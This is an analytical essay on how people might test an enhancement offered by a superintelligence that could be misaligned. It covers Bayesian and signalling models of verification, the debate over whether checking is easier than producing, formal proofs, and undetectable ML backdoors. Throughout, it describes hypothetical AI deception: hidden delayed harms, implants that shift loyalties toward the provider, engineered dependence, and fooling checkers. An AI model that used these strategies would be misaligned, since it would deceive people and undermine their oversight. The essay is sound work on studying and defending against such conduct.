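# Verification, reversibility and exit rights as safeguards on AI-provided human enhancement

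## What could be false about an AI's offer to enhance people?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to give people abilities beyond those they would otherwise have. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, count an intervention as an enhancement if it improves some part of a person's functioning beyond what people regard as normal or gives the person a capability that normal people lack. Here, the word means only a lasting change to a person's body or brain, or a device joined to it, that is meant to raise mental ability above the person's present level. Both a very gifted person and a very forgetful one can therefore receive an enhancement. The definition excludes tools such as Erler and Müller's example of a calculator, which does a long multiplication for its user but doesn't improve the user's own arithmetic.

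The brain-computer interface is the existing technology closest to the idea. It connects a brain directly to a computer, through either implanted electrodes or sensors outside the skull. Most of these systems serve patients, such as people with paralysis, who have used them to control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs. Interfaces that also stimulate the brain electrically were still in research and development when Erler and Müller surveyed them. The uses they describe in healthy people are modest. BrainCo, for instance, designed a headband that reads electrical activity at the scalp and reports pupils' attention to their teachers. Some Chinese schools have tried it, though researchers doubt that such headsets measure brain activity reliably.

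A superintelligence, in a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a hypothetical machine that far outperforms people in almost every field they care about. It is aligned if its final goals correspond to human goals and misaligned otherwise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the example of an aligned system whose final goal is to save humans from harm, on some reasonable definition of harm. A system can be misaligned without being hostile to people. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it could end up with goals that no human wants and pursue them through complex strategies without being conscious. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it does not justify great confidence either that AI systems seeking power for misaligned goals are a major threat to humanity's survival or that they are no threat to it.

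Suppose that a superintelligence, or something close to one, offers to make people smarter. No AI system has made such an offer, and nobody has shown how to raise an adult's intelligence far above its present level, so the arguments rest on theory and on evidence from smaller, related cases. The provider is the AI system that designs and offers the enhancement, and a checker is any person, institution or machine that tests the provider's claims. An offer is false if the provider presents the enhancement as serving the recipients but has designed it to serve the provider's own ends at their expense. Those ends may have come from people. *Misalignment or misuse?* raises the possibility that a few humans in control of an advanced AI would use it to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders, and an enhancement that made its recipients easier to lead would help them do so.

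### The case for accepting, and Shulman's objection

Some people want human enhancement because they fear AI. In *We have to Upgrade*, posted on the internet forum LessWrong in March 2023, the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, seems inevitable. He thought that humans as they are now would lose control soon after it arrived, that lasting alignment looks very hard, and that people lack the wisdom to handle even today's technology. He concluded that humans have no good outcome unless they become superintelligent as well. He roughly guessed that the upgrade was about 15 years away and the loss of control about six. Among the ways to shorten the wait, he listed an AGI that is good at science and stays aligned long enough to help. The plan therefore relies partly on an AI's help when, by his own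 account, its alignment would be unstable.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are not intelligent enough for their belief that they have solved the alignment problem to be good evidence that they have. Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might be. The page compares people today to the alchemists, who reliably mistook apparent knowledge for real knowledge. It favours biotechnology, slow steps and a halt to AI development, so it offers no argument for accepting enhancement from a superintelligence. But if people cannot tell whether an AI's proposal for solving alignment is safe or effective, they will have similar trouble with an AI's proposal for a better brain, because they would need the greater intelligence to judge it.

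Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the risks of advanced AI, replied to McCaleb two days after the post appeared. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023) wrote that giving an advanced AGI read-write access to human brains, meaning the power to observe and alter them, did not seem like "the thing to do with an AI that you don't trust". He added that an AGI which is trying to help will understand very well what people want to tell it through ordinary speech, and that humans are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they communicate. Together, these points create a dilemma for anyone who proposes a brain interface as a way to keep AI aligned, because people should not give this access to an AI they don't trust, and an AI they do trust would hardly need it.

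Shulman did see some uses for such interfaces. For example, they might let American and Chinese leaders verify that each was telling the truth about an AGI treaty. But he expected the enhancements on offer to let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most.

His remark about trust is a single sentence in a forum comment, and he did not develop it. It matters here because enhancement is a very direct form of write access. A treatment that improves thinking alters the brain the recipient will later use to judge the provider. He also does not say how an AI that people do not yet trust could come to deserve and receive their trust, which is the problem the safeguards have to solve.

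### Three kinds of false offer

The simplest false offer hides a harmful effect. For example, a gene treatment could sharpen memory within weeks, as the provider promised, but cause dementia in most recipients fifteen years later. By then hundreds of millions of people may have taken it, since the early recipients' improved memory would encourage others to accept the offer. A provider could use such a treatment to reduce the number of people capable of opposing it.

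A false offer can also change people's values or loyalties without their noticing. For example, an implant could make engineers faster at their work while also giving them a slight feeling of confidence whenever they read a proposal from the provider. Ten years later, many of them might hold senior posts because they are good at their jobs, and vote to give the provider control of the electricity grid. None of them would feel controlled, and they could defend the vote with reasons they sincerely believe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports a similar fear among people who expect a superintelligence to escape control. They fear manipulation that reliably overrides human judgment and values and leaves people as passive consumers of culture. Their fear is about AI-made content and conversation, but an implant would achieve the same result more directly. It would also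 make recipients' satisfaction useless as evidence, since they would be as happy with this implant as with a good one.

In the remaining case, every promised benefit is real, but the provider deceives recipients about the upkeep. For example, a treatment might double working memory but need a monthly adjustment that only the provider can make. Recipients who miss two adjustments end up with worse working memory than they started with. The provider says the upkeep is unavoidable, when in fact it chose the design to gain leverage over recipients. Once enough officials, doctors and soldiers depend on the adjustment, the provider can ask for a great deal in return for the next one. The offer is false because of the purpose behind the design and the lie about the alternatives. Dependence alone would not make it false, since many honestly marketed medical devices also need servicing.

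Weaker versions of the problem do not require superintelligence. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge its users towards choices that favour the company, and that a malicious third party could hijack a brain-computer interface. Hijacking differs because the device can become dangerous later even if its maker was honest. An enhancement that stays connected to its provider has this weakness for as long as the connection lasts, because the provider's goals may change or someone else may take over the channel.

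The list is also incomplete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people cannot foresee exactly how a misaligned superintelligence would harm them, just as a chess player facing a superhuman program can be certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Even if checkers ruled out dementia, altered loyalties and dependence, the enhancement could still cause harms they had not thought of.

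### When a provider would bother to deceive

Deception takes effort and risks discovery, so a misaligned provider has a reason to attempt it only while human consent or cooperation is still useful to it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes what happens after that, when a misaligned superintelligence that wants people's resources "will simply take them". For example, a system that can seize the electricity grid by force doesn't need to make the grid's engineers fond of it.

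Before that point, an AI still has reasons to want people's cooperation. They run the power stations and chip factories, and they can switch the AI off, withhold legal powers from it, or build a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the possibility that a far cleverer AI would persuade people to leave it plugged in. A false enhancement would serve the same end for longer than persuasion, because people whose loyalties have been altered may not want to change their minds back.

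So the danger of a false offer is greatest in a middle period, when the provider can design changes to the brain that people could not, but is still weak enough that a refusal would set it back. Nobody knows how long such a period would last. When it would end is also unclear, because even a strong provider may have reasons to seek consent. It may be unsure whether it would win an open conflict and prefer to avoid the risk. It may be strong enough to use force but find that fraud takes fewer resources. Or other powerful AI systems may oppose it.

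People could hardly be certain that the provider needed nothing from them, because a provider that wants their consent has every reason to appear not to need it. If they could be certain, the offer would look more sincere, since a misaligned system that needed nothing from them would have little reason to seek their consent. The safeguards also depend on the provider needing people, who can attach conditions while it wants something in return. Once it wants nothing, the conditions hold only if it chooses to honour them or someone can force it to, which is the main difficulty with any guaranteed right to leave.

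### Five safeguards and what each could do

Before accepting, people could insist on any of five safeguards:

- The provider hands over a design that people can inspect and understand.
- A small number of volunteers try the enhancement first, in stages, with a way back to their earlier state.
- Other AI systems check the design and the provider's claims on people's behalf.
- Some people stay unenhanced, to serve as a comparison, as judges or as a reserve.
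- Everyone who accepts keeps an exit right, meaning a guaranteed and usable power to refuse, stop or leave the arrangement.

A safeguard's evidence value is how much passing it should raise confidence that the offer is sincere. Its protective value is how much it limits the harm if the offer is false. A safeguard can have one without the other. Suppose 500 volunteers try the gene treatment that causes dementia after fifteen years, and they try it for two years while everyone else waits. The trial cannot reveal the dementia, so it has no evidence value against that harm, but while it lasts it keeps the number of victims at 500. If the authorities then take the clean result as proof of safety and open the treatment to everyone, that protection ends.

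The value of a safeguard also depends on which of three levels of threat it faces. The first is honest error, where the provider means well but has made a mistake. The second is a deceiver of about human ability, the kind that auditors, drug regulators and counter-intelligence officers already face. The third and hardest is a deceiver far smarter than its checkers. A document check that catches most honest mistakes may catch only some human fraud, and it may catch nothing from an author who understands the checkers better than they understand themselves. A superintelligent provider that lies is at the hardest level by definition. The easier levels still matter because even a well-meaning superintelligence can make mistakes about human brains, and because people may not know how capable their provider is.

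### How far a passed test should move belief

Evidence value has a standard measure, which comes from Bayes' rule for revising beliefs. Odds are the chance that the offer is sincere divided by the chance that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before the test and posterior odds are the odds after it:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | sincere) / P(pass | false)

P(pass | sincere) is the chance that a sincere offer passes the test, and P(pass | false) is the chance that a false one does. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which contains all the information a pass provides about whether the offer is sincere.

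Suppose an offer is as likely to be false as sincere, and that 95% of sincere offers would pass a test but only 5% of false ones would. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so a pass raises the odds that the offer is sincere to 19 to 1 and confidence in it from 50% to 95%. If the provider deceives well enough that 95% of its false offers also pass, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 and confidence stays at 50%, even though the checkers ran the same test and saw the same clean result. The table keeps the pass rate of sincere offers at 0.95 and varies the pass rate of false ones, starting from neutral and from sceptical odds.

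| Chance that a false offer passes | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | Confidence after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 95% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 79% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

The ratio depends almost entirely on how often false offers fail the test. How often sincere offers pass deserves less weight, because that rate cannot exceed 1 and so cannot raise the ratio far by itself. The failure rate of false offers is also harder for checkers to estimate, because they have no earlier false offers from superintelligent providers on which to try the test.

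When checkers are unsure how capable the provider is, even a modest chance that it can defeat the test removes much of the test's value. Suppose they think that, if the offer is false, there is a 90% chance that the deceiver has about human ability and passes 5% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is far smarter and passes 95% of the time. A false offer then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 6.8, and a pass supports 87% confidence in the offer instead of 95%. If the two kinds of deceiver are equally likely, that confidence falls to 66%.

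A safeguard's protective value matters when people decide whether to accept an offer, given how confident they are that it is sincere. On a simple calculation, they should accept if the odds of sincerity exceed the harm of a false offer divided by the benefit of a sincere one. At 95% confidence the odds are 19 to 1, so they should still refuse if a false offer would do twenty times as much harm as a sincere one would do good. A safeguard that halved the harm would make it right to accept, without changing anyone's beliefs about the provider. Some would count irreversible harm to a whole population as thousands of times worse than forgoing the benefit, and a test that left the odds at 19 to 1 would then be far from enough.

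### Why a test has to cost the liar more

What could make false offers fail more often than sincere ones? Economists have studied a closely related problem, called signalling, since the 1970s. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is before hiring. They can see features that the applicant can change at a cost, such as education, which Spence called signals. He argued that a signal distinguishes more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the less productive ones more. If it costs everyone the same, everyone who faces the same wage offer will choose the same amount of it, and the employer will learn nothing from it.

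His worked example has two groups of applicants, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Education of level y costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studies up to the threshold ends up with 2 − y\*, compared with 1 for not studying, and so is better off not studying if y\* is above 1. A more productive applicant who does the same ends up with 2 − y\*/2, and is better off studying if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly.

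A small change to Spence's numbers shows the effect of ability. If the less productive group becomes better at faking, so that each unit of education costs it c instead of 1, it forgoes the education only when the threshold y\* is above 1/c. At c = 0.6, the employer must set the threshold between about 1.67 and 2 to separate the groups. At c = 0.5, no threshold separates them. Economists call it pooling when both groups send the same signal, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.

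In Spence's model, weak applicants find the signal harder to acquire because they are weak. A false provider may be as able as a sincere one, so any extra burden in passing a test has to come from the deception itself. One such burden is concealment, since a treatment that causes dementia but looks harmless is harder to design than one that is harmless. That burden shrinks as the provider's ability grows, and may be close to nothing for a provider far smarter than its checkers. The other burden is what the provider must give up to pass. If people demand a working method for making the monthly adjustments themselves, a provider that wanted a hold over its recipients loses that hold by complying, and skill at concealment does not by itself win it back. Tests of this sort have a better chance against a cleverer opponent, but the provider may hand over a method that works for two years and then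 stops, or it may give up on dependence and alter recipients' loyalties instead.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed mathematically that honest signals can be stable at any cost to the sender, including none, and can even benefit the sender. An earlier paper, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), made the point in terms of the potential cost of cheating. Many people take signalling theory to mean that an honest signal must be costly to the honest party, and biologists long held a version of this view about animal displays. But a sincere provider need not make a great sacrifice to prove itself, because a test that demands little of it can still be informative if faking the result would be costly.

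A recent case shows a signal failing as it became easier to fake. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after language models made writing easy. A language model scored how well each application fitted the job advertised, from 0 to 18. Before the change, employers treated an application that scored one standard deviation higher as if the applicant had asked for $26 less, and better-fitted applications tended to take more effort. Afterwards, the average score rose from 5.16 to 7.50, while the average time applicants spent fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Employers' willingness to pay for a well-fitted application dropped sharply, and the score no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications.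 Applicants in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The job applicants were using a common tool to write better letters, and few of them meant any harm, but the mechanism carries over to an AI's offer to enhance people. The applications looked better than ever just as they stopped being much use for judging applicants, and an employer who judged by appearance alone would have seen an improvement.

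The natural response is to ask for evidence that is harder to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a job market in which applicants submit a written application, which AI can help produce, and can also complete a supervised work trial, where AI is no help. Enough of this harder evidence can restore the employer's ability to tell applicants apart. But under some conditions, requiring a higher capacity for checking leaves the employer knowing less, because the company selling the AI assistance responds by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. The model concerns hiring and its result depends on its assumptions, but it is still a reason not to assume that more checking must yield more knowledge when the party being examined can adapt.

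Two more features of Spence's job market are missing when a superintelligence offers an enhancement. First, his employers hire many people over the years, find out how productive they were, and correct their beliefs about what a given education is worth. The first recipients of an enhancement have no earlier cohort to learn from, and some of the harms would appear only after everyone had accepted. Second, Spence distinguished signals from indices, which are observable features that a person cannot alter at will, such as age. An index is useful to a checker because nobody can fake it. It is hard to name a feature that checkers could safely treat as an index when the provider writes its own explanations, designs its own device and chooses how to behave while people are watching.

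### What a failed test shows

A sincere provider may fail a test too. Its best design may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or the most beneficial change may be irreversible. Suppose that only 40% of sincere offers would pass some demanding test and that 10% of false ones would. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises confidence that the offer is sincere from 50% to 80%. A failure has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, and lowers that confidence only from 50% to 40%. Failure is therefore a good reason to decline the enhancement for now, but only weak evidence that the provider means harm. Treating every failure as proof of malice would also give honest providers a motive to make their designs look simpler than they are.

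The same reasoning applies to a provider that makes no offer. A benevolent AI might think people do better to develop such powers themselves than to receive them as a gift, so the lack of an offer is no sign of ill will. Making the offer is then mild evidence of misalignment. Suppose a sincere provider would make the offer 30% of the time, and a misaligned one that needs human consent would make it 90% of the time. If the odds that the provider is sincere start out even, the offer lowers them to 1 to 3, or 25% confidence, before any testing. Passing a test with a likelihood ratio of 19 then raises confidence to 86%, instead of the 95% it would reach from even odds.

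## Can people check a design made by something smarter than they are?

Before anyone takes the enhancement, the provider can give people the complete design to study for as long as they like. They might hope to learn what the parts are, what the parts do, and whether the result is good for the person who receives it. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

Existing laboratory tools can read the DNA in a gene treatment meant to improve memory, so people could check that it matches the sequence in the provider's documents. Working out what that DNA does to the brain is much harder. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. Decades later, neuroscientists still could not predict most of the worm's behaviour from the diagram, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Whether the treatment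 is good for the recipient also depends on things that no diagram shows. If a woman cares less about her old friends afterwards, she may have outgrown them, or the treatment may have harmed her.

### Yudkowsky's argument that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, which the institute carries on its website, gives reasons to expect that such an AI would kill everyone. It concerns the plans of powerful AI systems in general, but four of its points apply to an enhancement:

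- A system smarter than people searches options that they never consider, so they cannot mentally check everything it examined or see everything its output would do.
- The output takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. Reading it therefore does not tell them whether its consequences will be good.
- If people could not have made the plan themselves, it relies on at least one fact they did not know, namely that these steps lead to that result. They cannot then use their own knowledge to work out everything else the steps lead to.
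- People understand human minds especially poorly, as hypnosis, psychosis and optical illusions show. In a contest over minds, they should expect a superintelligence to beat them with strategies they wouldn't understand even after seeing them.

Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output powerful enough to save the world can be made safe to use by having people check it first. He adds that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

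He illustrates the point about minds with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could examine every pipe in its design and still not understand what the pipes do or why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that they don't know.

Knowing what each part of a design does is not enough to establish that the design is safe. Around 1930, American chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because, unlike the gases then in use, they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Engineers understood well how their machines cooled the air. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the same gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had hidden this from the engineers, who had not thought to examine what the gases would do there.

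Yudkowsky's argument is weaker where it infers that people can't check a plan because they couldn't have devised it. A student who would never have found a geometry proof can often follow it line by line. No human design meets his demand that people work out all of a plan's results, either. Drug regulators approve medicines without knowing all their effects, and most of those medicines help more than they harm. But a deceptive designer, unlike an honest one, has a strong reason to put the harm where nobody will look, so the argument is much stronger against a false offer than against a sincere one with mistakes in it.

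### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people who work on AI expect checking a solution to be much easier than producing one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but little time to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, yet anyone can quickly see whether it works. Computer scientists have made this idea precise. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check.

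Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called the claim that people could not check such plans probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". But he conceded in a footnote that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on by using facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time. He added that many bad actions have no recognisable consequences for years, as with the treatment that causes dementia after fifteen years.

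John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he pointed out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it's no surprise that checking is easier there. As a counterexample, he offered the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will halt.

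Christiano replied in the comments that this compares an easy case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. If asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, he could make one of twelve inches. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but he could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, he would send back any program if he could not tell whether it halted. He thought the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from ordinary life anyway, where reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

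Wentworth answered that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. A checker facing an opponent must cover every possible input, because the opponent will look for one that fools the checker. Christiano replied that under the same threat nobody would dare to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation work. He granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security flaw. But confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out is usually easy, and he expected people to use AI systems to point flaws out. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, says much the same in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

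They also disagreed about what known examples show. Christiano asked for an example of a software flaw that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth replied that if people could not recognise such flaws, they would mostly fail to notice them, so a lack of known examples is very weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano answered that people could still look for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to recognise. He had looked at some entries from a contest for innocent-looking code with a hidden malicious effect, and he thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. He added that software also offers an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a flaw can prove it by successfully attacking the program, whether or not anyone followed the explanation.

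That answer is much less useful for changes to the brain. A hacker can demonstrate a flaw in an afternoon, but fully demonstrating that a treatment causes dementia after fifteen years takes fifteen years, unless biologists find an early sign they trust. There is also no obvious way to show that an implant has changed someone's loyalties, since the recipient will sincerely defend the new ones. Most of Christiano's examples come from fields where people learn the truth fairly soon and can tolerate a mistake.

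Two years later, Wentworth (2024) returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He claims that if he thoroughly researched almost any object he had bought, he would find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen can keep someone's neck at a slightly awkward angle for months before the person works out why it hurts. Another example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows air out of the room, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer standing in front of the cold stream may never realise how much cooling is lost.

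Several commenters replied that Wentworth had changed the question. They argued that people can tell whether a chair holds them or a bottle leaks far more easily than they could make either one, and that civilisation depends on this. Wentworth agreed that some properties are easy to check, but said that these rarely include everything that matters. If survival depends on even one property that people cannot check, being able to check the others easily does not save them. For an enhancement, that property could be that it doesn't make the user favour its provider.

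Christiano's best idea for this problem is that people can refuse any design they cannot follow and ask for a simpler one, so they don't have to judge everything a superintelligence might produce. For example, they might accept only gene variants that millions of healthy people already carry. Medical records would show how those people's lives had gone, and the provider could not have influenced records made before it existed. This rule would allow only modest improvements, and thousands of common variants might interact badly in one person who received them all. But it would still leave some benefit, which contradicts the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's argument, that nothing worth having would remain once people insisted on understanding it. People would still lose most of the benefit that made the offer attractive.

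### Proofs that a weaker mind can check

There is one kind of claim for which the author's intelligence makes no difference. A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A short computer program can check the whole list without understanding the subject. Here is a very small one about a brain implant:

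1. If the switch is off, the battery delivers no current. (Assumption)
2. If the battery delivers no current, the electrodes do not stimulate the brain. (Assumption)
3. If the switch is off, the electrodes do not stimulate the brain. (Follows from 1 and 2)

A superintelligence cannot make an invalid step valid, so its intelligence won't help it get a bad proof accepted unless it can corrupt the checking program. The method also works on a useful scale. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. A superintelligent provider could presumably write such a proof much faster, and people would only have to run the checking program. The best reply to Wentworth's halting example, which a commenter on his post made,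 is that checking a proof that a program does its job is easy, even though deciding whether any given program does so is impossible in general.

A design is not necessarily unsafe just because its provider offers no proof of safety. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* explains that Gödel and Turing showed that no algorithm can tell which statements have a proof or disproof. If a search for a proof has found nothing, there may be no proof, or the search may not have gone far enough. A safe design may have no safety proof that people could ever check.

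When a proof would be too long to read, people can sometimes question the prover instead. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a prover of unlimited ability, choosing some of the questions at random. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE. This means that the yes-or-no problems whose answers such a checker can verify in reasonable time, with only a tiny chance of error (IP), are exactly the ones a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). "Reasonable" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE includes the problem of deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size.

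The central trick works even on a tiny case. Suppose an implant has two switches, x and y, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and stimulates the brain if at least one is on. The formula g(x, y) = x + y − xy gives 1 for every setting that causes stimulation and 0 for the setting that doesn't. The provider claims that three of the four settings cause stimulation, which means that the values of g for all four add up to 3. A checker could try all four, but imagine she can calculate g only once.

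1. She asks for the total over both values of y, with x left open. The honest answer is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1. Putting in x = 0 and x = 1 gives 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim.
2. She picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random and uses it as x. If she picks 10, the provider's answer commits it to a total of 11.
3. She asks for g(10, y). The honest answer is 10 + y − 10y, or 10 − 9y. Putting in y = 0 and y = 1 gives 10 + 1 = 11, which matches again.
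4. She picks a random value for y in the same way, such as 7. The provider's formula gives 10 − 63 = −53. She now makes her one calculation, g(10, 7) = 10 + 7 − 70 = −53, and accepts the claim.

To claim a false total of 4, a provider would need an answer in step 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. The true answer is x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these meet at x = 0, so the provider can avoid lying again only if she happens to pick 0. If she picks 10, it has to defend a total of 21 when the true total is 11. It might answer 20 − 19y, which passes her next check because its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 1, which add up to 21. If she then picks y = 7, that formula gives −113 but her own calculation gives −53, so she catches the lie.

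The provider gets away with a lie at most about 2% of the time, and she can make that chance as small as she likes by drawing her random numbers from a wider range. With 100 switches there would be about 10³⁰ settings, far too many to try, but she would need only 100 rounds. The provider's intelligence doesn't help it unless it can predict or influence her random choices. With two provers that could not communicate, she could check a larger class of claims.

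### The gap between a proof and a good outcome

These methods can protect people against a far smarter liar, but only for claims about something that people have described exactly. In the small proof above, the third line follows from the first two, but the second is an assumption that could be false. Some implants can draw power from outside the body. A cochlear implant, for instance, receives its power through the skin. If a radio signal could drive the electrodes while the battery delivered nothing, the implant could stimulate the brain with its switch off, and the proof-checking program would still accept every step.

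A proof about a design can be correct and still miss a flaw if it relies on a simplified model. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to make common processors leak secrets through the traces they leave when they run instructions ahead of time. Earlier proofs about software had generally missed such leaks because they relied on simpler models of a processor, in which the leaks did not exist.

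A model of the brain would be far worse. To prove that a memory treatment will not cause dementia, the provider would need a model that predicts how treated brain cells age over decades. People have no such model. The provider could supply one, but no formal proof can show that it matches living brains. People would have to test that with experiments that take as long as the harm takes to appear.

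A proof also needs a formal specification of what it should prove, and nobody knows how to write one for "leaves your values intact". One attempt might require recipients to give the same answers to 1,000 moral questions before and after the enhancement. A good enhancement could fail this test, since people who think better should change their minds about some things. The test could also miss tampering that changed only the answer to a question not on the list, such as whether the provider should run the electricity grid. The specification would have to distinguish changes that come from understanding more from changes that come from tampering, and philosophers disagree about how to do that even for ordinary education.

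Wentworth makes the same point about buying a refrigerator. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best by his long-term values, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. One reply in the same discussion is that the problem has little to do with the computational difficulty of checking, because nobody has stated it in a form that a computer could work on, so extra computing power would not solve it.

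People can still ask for proofs of narrower claims, such as that an implant's circuit never delivers more than a certain current, or that its software has no command for changing settings remotely. They would also have to take devices apart to confirm that the hardware matches the description, which engineers know how to do. Commenters under Wentworth's 2022 post described a similar approach used by websites. It is hard to verify that a page of code from a stranger is harmless, so many sites accept only a simple formatting language in which a harmful page is much harder to write. An authority that licensed enhancements could likewise refuse every design with a radio receiver or self-updating software. Such rules would remove some of the ways an insincere offer could do harm, although they would not show whether an offer is sincere.

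### Flaws that no efficient inspection can find

Inspectors who know what they are looking for and have the complete design sometimes still cannot find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for some machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their behaviour from examples, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application. The bank's accuracy tests will still look normal.

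The company can plant a backdoor in any model that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. For certain kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. The proofs rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, roughly that some mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. If those assumptions hold, a superintelligent inspector with realistic computing power would also fail to find the backdoor.

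The bank could ask the company to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues think this could work when the bank knows which procedure it wants and is only buying computing power. It is considerably harder when the supplier provides the expertise. People who accept an enhancement from a superintelligence are in that harder position, because its expertise is their whole reason for accepting.

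Two later papers limit this result. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that people can sometimes remove a flaw without finding it. In its example, a program that should add numbers gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number such as 7, has the program work out 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common total. A corrupted answer to 20 + 30 would not matter, because the user never asks the program for that sum. The method depends on knowing that correct addition follows simple rules, and the paper's results for machine-learning models need similar assumptions about the right answers.

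*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, such as the "approve" or "refuse" on each past loan application. If training can teach the model a secret rule from those labels, an inspector with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and that the inspector could not recover. But the inspector needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, which full access to the model does not provide. The 2022 result also still holds, because its backdoors do not enter through the labels.

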